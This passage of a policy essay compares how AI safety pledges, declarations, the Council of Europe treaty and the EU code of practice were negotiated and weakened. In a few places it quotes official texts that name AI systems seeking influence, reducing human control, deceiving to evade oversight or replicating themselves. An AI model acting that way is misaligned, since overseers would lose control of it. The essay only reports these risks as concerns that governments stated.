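Both clauses also depend on what "current" means. If it means current at signing, the July clause covers every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it means current when a new model is released, the clause covers only a model stronger than all its rivals at that time.

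The new scope was stricter for trailing companies, but the September text also added qualifications. Companies would now pay attention to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A new sentence in the introduction recognised that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI.

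The sentence about roles looks more like a correction than dilution. Wang and colleagues argue that some pledges made little sense for some signatories, such as a company that mostly does not develop models promising to protect model weights. The phrase about contracts is harder to defend, because a company negotiates its own contracts and could agree to terms that restrict what it shares. It is unclear from the published versions who asked for either change. They show that membership can grow while a text becomes stricter in one respect and looser in others. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

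### The G7 code

The White House had also promised in July 2023 to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published one in late October through the Hiroshima Process, which Japan led. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Many resemble the White House pledges, including those on testing, security, public reporting and ways to identify AI-generated content. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants at the summit expected the code to become a baseline for frontier developers.

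Outsiders originally had no regular way to learn who was following the code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a scheme in which companies answer the same questions about how they apply it. The OECD publishes the answers, which makes companies easier to compare. But taking part is voluntary and companies describe their own conduct, so the scheme shares a weakness with the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

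### What the Bletchley Declaration committed anyone to

The first global AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria.

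The governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also agreed that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood the models' capabilities. This was a strong statement of the risks for a text that both the United States and China had to accept.

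The promises were much weaker. The governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to continue a global dialogue, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The closest they came to accepting a duty to reduce risk was a promise to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the dangers of frontier AI.

The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and two passages allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Each country could decide whether to classify AI systems by risk, what safety policies to adopt and whether to make any of them law. The governments said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans and set no consequence for refusing.

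Matt Clifford, who had represented the British prime minister in preparing the summit, confirmed this reading six days later. When an MP asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford said it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". This criticism fits the declaration's promises better than its diagnosis, since governments had never before agreed on a statement about what frontier AI was and why it might be dangerous.

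### From the October draft to the final text

In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of a draft of the Bletchley Declaration dated 16 October. British officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The quoted parts differ from the final text in several places.

| Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
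|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm could come from models' "most dangerous capabilities" | It could come from their "most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and loss of control are the source of "the most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | There may be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
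| Governments will focus on "clear evaluation metrics" | They will focus on "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The new wording kept "catastrophic" and strengthened "significant" harm to "serious" harm. The most important cut was the claim that AI systems might seek influence for themselves, which illustrated what a loss of control might look like. The replacement is vaguer but also broader, because a system can depart from human intentions without seeking influence. Some governments may also have thought the original claim too speculative, so the change could be partly a correction.

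The change from "clear" to "appropriate" metrics is a more obvious loss, because clear metrics would have let outsiders compare how countries or companies were doing. But the October draft already asked only for "context-appropriate" transparency, so not every qualifier was added late.

Clifford declined to tell MPs what individual governments had said in the negotiations, so these changes cannot be matched to particular objections. He did say that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious beforehand, and that governments still disagreed about whether developers should release powerful models openly, whether bias and economic inequality count as safety issues, and what countries without AI companies should get from the technology.

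The Bletchley Declaration does not mention open models. Governments that wanted safety to include bias and inequality got a paragraph on fairness, privacy and human rights, and those that wanted a narrower definition got the passages on frontier AI. Developing countries got support for building their own AI capacity. Negotiators can reach agreement by adding something for each camp as well as by removing what one of them dislikes, but a text that grows this way no longer indicates which issues should come first.

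The weak promises may reflect disagreements among Western governments as well as China's involvement. Clifford told MPs that the hosts had to keep the text "relatively high-level", and in the same answer he stressed how important it was to include China. But in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that the Chinese had been easier to engage than expected. Researchers in Beijing described the risks much as Western safety researchers did, including the possibility that AI systems could copy themselves. Among the Western governments, the European Commission wanted the summit's approach to fit its own AI law. Fortune (2023) wrote that few firm commitments could be expected from a first compromise among governments with such different aims and legal systems.

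Clifford also told ChinaTalk that the British had expected from the first day that the global layer of agreement would be thin. If so, the October draft was probably already modest, because its writers had no reason to include duties they expected others to reject. Comparing drafts can miss this kind of dilution, which can also be hard to distinguish from a sensible decision to ask only for what is attainable. Clifford defended the thin text by saying that China felt behind in AI in 2023 and was willing to talk, and that even this much agreement might have been impossible six months later.

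### What the meeting started

Several of the summit's most practical results are not in the declaration. One was an international report on the state of AI science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which ministers from the countries present supported on the second day. Each country could nominate experts, and the report was meant to be finished before the next summit, six months later. It was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which presumably made it easier for governments with very different policies to support it.

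The safety institutes were national projects. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, but it grew out of a taskforce that had started work months earlier. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that the taskforce had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and had used the summit as a deadline for presenting its first findings. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The declaration did not require either government to create one. The summit probably affected the timing and publicity of the institutes more than the decision to build them.

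Only ten countries and the EU joined the arrangement on testing, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China attended a separate ministerial session that day. Clifford denied that there had been a dispute over testing. He said the hosts had always planned a session for like-minded countries, because the tests would be intrusive and involve national security, and because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. The summit thus produced a weak statement for everyone and a more demanding arrangement for a smaller group that already cooperated on security.

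The summit documents differ on how demanding the testing agreement was. Sunak's government reported in the chair's summary that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the session, is worded more cautiously. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Governments and companies accepted that tests should take place before and after release, but no company explicitly promised in the statement to hand over a model.

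Such access depended on separate agreements. Clifford told MPs that three leading laboratories had already agreed in principle to let the British taskforce test their models, and that lawyers were still negotiating the details. The government wanted to test the models in the form the public would use, without the companies recording its questions, and was not asking for the weights. Clifford said that the companies could "in theory" still "renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

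The summit coincided with firmer action elsewhere. Days before it, President Biden issued an executive order requiring certain companies to tell the government about their training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security. Carnegie Endowment (2023) credited the summit with spurring this and other steps, including the appointment of the first director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body created by four of the White House signatories. At Britain's request, seven companies also published their safety policies on 27 October. Some of this would surely have happened anyway, but the summit gave officials and companies a public deadline. Ciaran Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, judged that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety.

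Participants also discussed stronger measures. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, that governments should test models during training, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. These proposals would have given governments and companies specific measures to carry out or refuse. The participants agreed to discuss them again at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

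## 2024: the Seoul company commitments and the Council of Europe treaty

Britain and South Korea hosted the next AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Days earlier, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, had adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. In Seoul, companies made fairly precise promises that no court can enforce. The treaty creates legal duties but lets each state decide how to apply them to private companies.

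### A procedure for holding back a model

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, including nine that had already signed the White House pledges. The newcomers were Mistral AI from France, xAI from the United States, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), begins with a shortened version of all eight White House pledges, so the newcomers accepted those too.

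The new part is a procedure for severe risks. A company sets thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, assesses its models against them, and adds safeguards where a risk is too high. If safeguards cannot bring the risk below the threshold, the company does not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised that, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

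| Commitment | What the company undertakes | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Assess frontier models before release, and before and during training | Assessment around training only "as appropriate"; outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" |
| II. Set thresholds | State when a severe risk would be intolerable, explain why, and monitor how close a model is | "Unless adequately mitigated"; input from home governments "as appropriate" |
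| III. Describe safeguards | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | The company chooses the safeguards |
| IV. Act on the thresholds | Continue only if the remaining risk is below the threshold, and otherwise stop | Continue if "they assess" that it is below; stop "in the extreme" |
| V. Improve | Keep investing in assessments, thresholds and safeguards | More safeguards "as needed" |
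| VI. Be accountable | Follow commitments I to V and assign staff and money to them | "Sufficient resources" |
| VII. Be transparent | Report publicly on I to VI and give governments and other trusted bodies more detail | Exceptions for added risk and for commercial secrets whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm; more detail "as appropriate" |
| VIII. Explain outside involvement | Describe the part outsiders play in assessing risks and compliance | "If at all" |

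In the Bletchley Declaration, the phrase "as appropriate" gave governments discretion over whether to act on the dangers of frontier AI. The phrase appears four times in the Seoul commitments, where it mostly gives companies discretion over when to test and how far to involve outsiders. It never qualifies the duty to set thresholds, publish a framework or hold back a dangerous model.

That discretion still matters because a company that tests only before release may discover a dangerous capability after training is finished, when a thief could already steal the model's weights. The text also leaves open what a company should tell its government while it is training a model, a question Belfield (2025) took up in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*.

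Even so, the commitments were much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which had only encouraged developers to be open about their plans. Outsiders could now check whether a company had published a document by a certain date, and whether the document contained thresholds and a plan for what to do when a model reached them.

### Each company sets its own limit

The Seoul text gives all sixteen companies the same procedure and lets each choose its own threshold. This avoids negotiating a common threshold, which would have had to suit the least willing company.

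Suppose two companies rate the danger of their models from 0 to 100. Company A sets its threshold at 20 and company B at 60. Each trains a model that scores 70, and safeguards bring both scores down to 50. B can then release its model without breaking its promise, while A can keep its promise only by adding more safeguards or stopping.

A could also raise its threshold to 60 and release the model. Under the commitments, a company's approach "may evolve in the future" as the science develops, provided the company publishes the change and its reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science.

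The Seoul commitments resemble the treaties Gilligan describes, in which members have different duties, but they lack the bargain that made those members do more. No company had to tighten its threshold in exchange for another doing the same, so a cautious company got nothing from its rivals in return.

Comparing companies is also harder than in the example, because they don't have to use the same scale. They may base a threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites British government guidance that called for "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. Under the looser Seoul wording, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold,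 and an assessment by the company's own staff could satisfy that. Pistillo also reports criticism that early company policies defined their thresholds too vaguely. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with biological or chemical weapons.

The commitments probably changed little for some signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a policy with thresholds in 2023, and the British announcement called for new frameworks only from companies without one. Makanju hoped that the commitments would spread practices like OpenAI's. Companies that had no such policy had more to change, so in this case wider membership may have increased the agreement's effect.

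The commitments, however, cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company behind the frontier still had to publish a framework, but the commitments, like the White House pledges of July 2023, might never apply to its models.

It is unclear whether the hosts ever proposed a common threshold. If they did not, the companies' freedom to set their own was part of the design rather than a concession. That freedom was also defensible, because nobody in 2024 knew how to measure most of these risks well enough to set one limit for every company. Several supporters saw the commitments as a step toward law. Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, as later happened in California with SB 53.

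The British government was less eager to discuss compulsion. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access. The magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

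### The governments' texts and China's absence

The governments in Seoul promised less than the companies did. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten states and the EU recognised that frontier developers have a particular responsibility and said they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". They did not promise to check whether companies kept them. In an annex, they affirmed the importance of cooperating on the science of AI safety.

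A larger group signed a statement at the ministers' session the next day.

| Text | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, and 20 from February 2025 | Zhipu signed in Seoul; MiniMax and 01.ai joined later |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | Ten states and the EU | Not a signatory |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 states and the EU | Took part in the discussions but is not a signatory |

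At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers described the dangers of AI more precisely than governments had at Bletchley. In their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, including through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation". The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned only "unintended issues of control".

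The evidence that China's absence from the signatories led to the sharper wording is weak. Matt Clifford had found that Chinese researchers shared the worry about AI systems copying themselves. The ministers could also draw on the interim scientific report that Bengio's team had published just before the summit. And Brazil, like China, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign in Seoul.

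The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers' own wording was weaker. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They could have done this and produced only proposals to discuss. They also attached no consequence to a model reaching a government threshold, whereas the companies had at least promised to stop at their own thresholds.

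In their commitments, the companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements their home governments were party to. A shared government threshold could therefore have set a minimum for all the companies, but governments had not agreed on one, so the companies had little to align with.

The British announcement said that China had attended in person and joined the ministers' discussion of safety, and that the hosts looked forward to working with it further. It did not explain why China had not signed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these commitments and the Seoul ones contain similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. *Frontier Safety Policies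 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese signatories also promised to assess safety before making a model public and to keep testing it afterwards.

MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, together with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. The company pledges therefore had more Chinese participation than the governments' statement did. A company can make such a pledge without its government endorsing a text that other governments wrote.

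### How the treaty lost its rules for companies

The Council of Europe's treaty deals mainly with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafting committee began with a strict text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed in June 2022. That draft banned several practices and applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The chair issued a new version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in January 2023.

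| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | Final treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered like public bodies | Covered, but with weaker duties | Each state must address the risks, but chooses whether to apply the treaty's main rules or take "other appropriate measures" |
| Defence and security | National defence excluded | National defence excluded | National defence excluded, and states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security |
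| Banned practices | Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, and public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer emotions | No list of bans | Each state must assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium |

The bans were much like the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn up for the European Commission's expert group, and they disappeared similarly early. The chair removed the list of bans before the committee had finished a first reading of the text. The January version also lacked an appendix that had given states a common model for assessing risks. Under the final wording, a state could consider a ban on social scoring, decide against it and still comply.

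The treaty's rules for companies became weaker in two steps. The January draft still covered companies, but for services such as health care, housing and employment, it only required governments to ensure that AI complied with existing law "insofar as" that law already required companies to respect human rights. This clause would add little in countries whose laws required little of companies. In the final treaty, the main rules apply automatically only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each state declares how it will deal with other companies.

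The exemptions for defence and for national security have different origins. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside its remit, so the exclusion in the first draft was not a concession. National security is a wider category that can include surveillance by police and intelligence services. The June 2022 draft let a state restrict certain procedural rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision, on national security grounds, but only where necessary and proportionate. The final text lets a state exclude national security activities from the treaty altogether, though they must still comply with international human rights law, which already applied without the treaty.

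The published drafts do not show which governments sought these changes. Rights groups could take part as observers, but Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* states that the committee excluded civil society organisations from the drafting "at the behest of the USA". The United States is not a member of the Council of Europe, so this suggests that the committee was willing to make concessions to keep it involved. It does not prove that American negotiators also demanded the choice over companies.

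Letting governments choose whether to apply the main rules to companies looks like dilution on two of the three criteria. Both early drafts contained an obligation to apply them, which the final treaty made optional. Norway, at least, still wanted it, since it declared on the day it signed that it would apply those rules to companies. The treaty's wide membership makes it plausible that the committee gave up the obligation to win acceptance, but the drafts alone cannot confirm this.

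### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU and five non-member states: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories. France, Germany and Italy are not among the 21, so the leaflet presumably counts them through the EU's signature.

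The softer clause may have helped to bring in countries outside Europe, but so far they have only signed the treaty. Only the EU has ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. Switzerland was discussing ratification in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The United States signed under President Biden, but its current government says it totally rejects global governance of AI and seems unlikely to ratify.

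Only three signatories have said how they will treat companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", while Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's main rules to them. The EU will do this through its AI Act and possibly other EU laws. The Act became law in 2024, well before the EU ratified the treaty, so the treaty probably changes little for companies there. It could change more in a state without such a law, but no such state has ratified it yet.

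### Precise and voluntary, or binding and optional

The Seoul commitments and the treaty won acceptance in much the same way, by letting each party decide the most contentious point for itself. Companies chose the risk level at which they would stop, and states chose how to regulate companies. The commitments and the treaty differ in what happens when a party falls short.

A company that releases a model even though its own tests put the risk above its published threshold has broken its Seoul promise, and anyone who saw the test results could show it. But the promise itself gives nobody a right to sue, and the company might not publish the results.

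Suppose the treaty is in force and a government does nothing about companies whose hiring software discriminates against women. The government has a legally binding duty to address such risks, but if it chose "other appropriate measures", it could argue that its existing equality law is enough, or perhaps even a leaflet of advice to employers. A breach would therefore be difficult to prove.

Both texts at least require the parties to put their choice in writing. As Simmons found with human rights treaties, a written commitment helps most when people inside a country can use it. Norwegian campaigners could point to their government's declaration and ask why a company was not following the treaty's rules, while Ukrainian campaigners would first have to argue about which measures are appropriate.

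## 2024 to 2026: the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The Act describes the duties of these models' developers in a few general sentences, and the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 supplies the detail.

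All developers of such models must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must document how their models work. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the text quoted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

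A duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could mean an afternoon of in-house tests or a month of work by outside experts. A company that signs the code accepts the code's reading of such phrases. In return it gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Non-signatories may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

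*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so regulators could still find that a signatory has broken it.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups and write the code. It required them to be independent and have no financial interest in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international scientific report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

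No participant had a veto over the wording, so the least willing company could not set the limit as Underdal described. The largest companies still had some bargaining power, because a code that no leading developer signed would have been of little use. They had less than a government has at a summit, because refusing to sign would not free them from the Act.

The experts released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The final text came about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The experts received 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. In the second and third drafts they explained what they had changed and often whose complaint had prompted the change, whereas the negotiators at Bletchley left no comparable record.

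### Five provisions in four texts

The table follows five provisions from the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to the final code. All five apply only to models with systemic risk.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Five: automated research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Four: discrimination leaves the list | The same four |
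| Other risks to fundamental rights | Companies "may identify" them | Companies must consider them | Companies select them if they are foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | Companies must draw on them when listing possible risks, then decide which are systemic |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks expertise | For every systemic risk identified, unless the model is similar to a safe one | Much the same, but covering tests of the model rather than the wider risk assessment |
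| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and "appropriate" protections | Channels and protections under EU law, for companies with more than 50 employees | A promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks | No separate promise; non-retaliation is an example of a "healthy risk culture" |
| Public reports | Publish the safety framework and model reports, with redactions | Publish these or similar documents, such as model cards | Publish only where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Publish summaries, and only where necessary |

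The duties to publish and to protect whistleblowers became weaker. The requirement for outside evaluation became weaker and then stronger. An earlier draft removed fundamental rights from the compulsory list, and the final text partly reversed that change.

### How discrimination left the list

Two of the first draft's six risks are missing from the final four. The experts merged one of them, automated AI research, in which models help to build better models, into loss of control. The final definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve AI systems on their own.

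Large-scale discrimination did lose its place on the compulsory list of risks. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a list for "potential consideration", along with threats to privacy and free expression. The second draft had given the example of models used in important automated decisions, which could discriminate illegally against large numbers of people. In the third draft, the experts wrote that some of the risks left off the compulsory list were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act, or EU laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better.

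This argument has some basis in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination does not depend on a model being advanced, since even a simple program can sort job applicants unfairly. But the same definition includes fundamental rights among the things that a systemic risk can harm, so legislators evidently expected some threats to rights to qualify. After March 2025, however, none of the compulsory risks was mainly about rights.

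Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the Commission that month, arguing that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed. The final text moved partway back towards their position by requiring companies to use risks to non-discrimination, privacy and other rights as examples when they list possible systemic risks.

Suppose a developer finds that its model ranks women below equally qualified men. Under the final code, the developer has to consider whether this is a systemic risk. It could decide that it is not because weaker models do the same, which would mean the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Biological weapons are on the compulsory list, so the developer cannot exclude them on these grounds.

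The final text improved after the protest, but the experts also received comments from many other people who may have wanted the same change. The move in March is also hard to classify. It removed a duty that some legislators still wanted, but the experts gave a legal reason for it and did not mention any company objecting to the duty.

### Outside tests, public reports and whistleblowers

The European Commission's second draft describes a disagreement over outside evaluation. Developers said that there were too few qualified evaluators and that compulsory testing might turn into government approval before release. Other participants wanted strict, mandatory testing. The experts responded by specifying when a company needed outside assessors and making clear that it could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

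In March 2025 the drafters made outside assessment the default for every systemic risk that a company identified. They gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors and let them turn down any assessor who would not protect trade secrets. There was talk of removing the requirement, but the final version kept it, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

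The main exemption from outside evaluation is for a model at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which the company must know well enough to make the comparison. A company can usually use the exemption when it releases a cheaper model that scores no higher than its own previous one on relevant tests. It cannot do so when it catches up with a rival that keeps the details of its model secret, even though an equally capable model is already on the market.

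This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but a model released before the code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's risk assessment, provided the company has no other reason to think the model unsafe. In March the experts had warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole".

A company is also excused if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. A public call lasting 20 business days, for example, is an adequate search. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption was reasonable while the field was young, but it makes the duty depend on how many evaluators are available.

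Public reporting is the clearest case of dilution. The first draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and reports on individual models. Developers complained that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so in December the experts relaxed the rules on redaction and accepted shorter documents. In March they required publication only where it was necessary to assess and reduce risk. They said this fitted the Act better and noted that companies commonly published such documents already.

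The final text is weaker still. The third draft let a company withhold commercial secrets only if publishing them would do harm disproportionate to the benefit for society. The final code lets it remove material to "protect sensitive commercial information". The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish a safety framework without any test of whether this was necessary, so in this one respect the code, though attached to a law, commits companies to less than a voluntary promise did.

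But the code gives the regulator much more information than it gives the public. Companies must send the AI Office their unredacted framework and a report on each model, and may remove from the report only what national security law requires. No government received this under the Seoul commitments. The change hurts journalists, researchers and campaigners more than it hurts officials, and it leaves the public more dependent on how well those officials do their job.

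The AI Office will also receive companies' model reports, which make the full case for a model's safety, later than first proposed. The first draft required companies to send the reports before deciding to release a model. Developers worried that this implied a need for approval, so the second draft made the reports due at release. Under the final code, the AI Office may let a company acting in good faith send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release.

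The final code gives whistleblowers only weak protection. In the second draft, the experts summarised companies' existing obligations under the EU's whistleblower directive. Some participants objected that a summary could differ from the law and cause confusion. In March, the experts replaced the summary with a short promise not to retaliate, partly because the directive's requirements did not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees.

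In the final text, Samwald and colleagues list non-retaliation among several possible signs of a healthy risk culture, along with others such as anonymous staff surveys. A company must promote such a culture but need not show every sign. Its staff keep whatever protection the directive gives them. The loss matters most for people in very small companies, and perhaps for someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule, because the Act applies the directive to reports of infringements.

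The experts also dropped all of the second draft's performance indicators, which were specific measures of whether a company was doing what it promised. They explained that several were easy to meet without serving their purpose. One counted the hours that engineers spent drawing out a model's abilities. A company could have met it by working slowly, so removing it was probably a correction.

Another indicator, which is harder to game, would have given outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The European Commission's third draft dropped the deadline without setting another, though it added free credits for researchers to use the models.

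### What lobbying can explain

There is strong evidence, some of it official, that developers had better access than other participants. The experts drew on a workshop for developers when they wrote the first draft. In March 2025, with only one round of drafting left, the European Commission wrote that they "plan to invite" civil society groups and other industries to additional workshops. All participants could send written comments and attend the working groups, but developers also met separately with the experts.

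Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, investigated the process and criticised this arrangement in April 2025. The US government wrote to the Commission the same month to object to the code. In June, Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who had long worked for the Commission, and the policy researcher Amin Oueslati argued that American companies were weakening the code.

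These accounts show who had access and what they asked for. They do not prove on their own that access changed the text, since a company may have asked for something the experts were going to do anyway. The American letter arrived after the third draft had removed discrimination from the compulsory list and made publication conditional, so it could have influenced only later changes, such as the lower status of whistleblower protection. American officials and companies may, however, have made the same points earlier.

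The experts' own notes are better evidence of why the code changed. They wrote that they had revised the publication rules following feedback from developers, and had streamlined the companies' assessments of their own frameworks after complaints about paperwork. This shows that developers' objections led to some concessions. The notes do not show whether the private workshops mattered more than the written comments, or whether the experts gave way because they were convinced or because they feared that companies would not sign.

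The experts had good reason to hold workshops with developers, who would have to carry out the measures and knew things about testing frontier models that few outsiders did. But they could have held these workshops and still given civil society groups equal time. Written comments are a poor substitute, especially as participants had only until 15 January to respond to a long draft published on 19 December.

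Developers also had a serious legal argument. The code exists to help companies show that they comply with the Act, so it is a doubtful place to create duties that the Act does not contain. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not explicitly require them to publish safety reports. If the early drafts went too far, cutting them back corrected a legal error, even though the public lost a useful source of information. The experts could reply that outsiders help to find risks, so publication is part of reducing them. The final wording is a compromise that requires publication where it is necessary to reduce risks.

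Lobbying by developers does not explain the changes that went against them. The experts tightened the exemption from outside evaluation in March, when developers were still complaining about a shortage of evaluators. They also extended how long companies must keep records of serious incidents, from 12 months in the second draft to 36 months in the third and five years in the final code.

### What the final safety chapter demands

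The final chapter is still far more demanding than the Seoul commitments. Like the Seoul text, it lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. But the company has to divide each risk into tiers, justify the limit it chooses, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company must have this framework ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and review it at least once a year after that.

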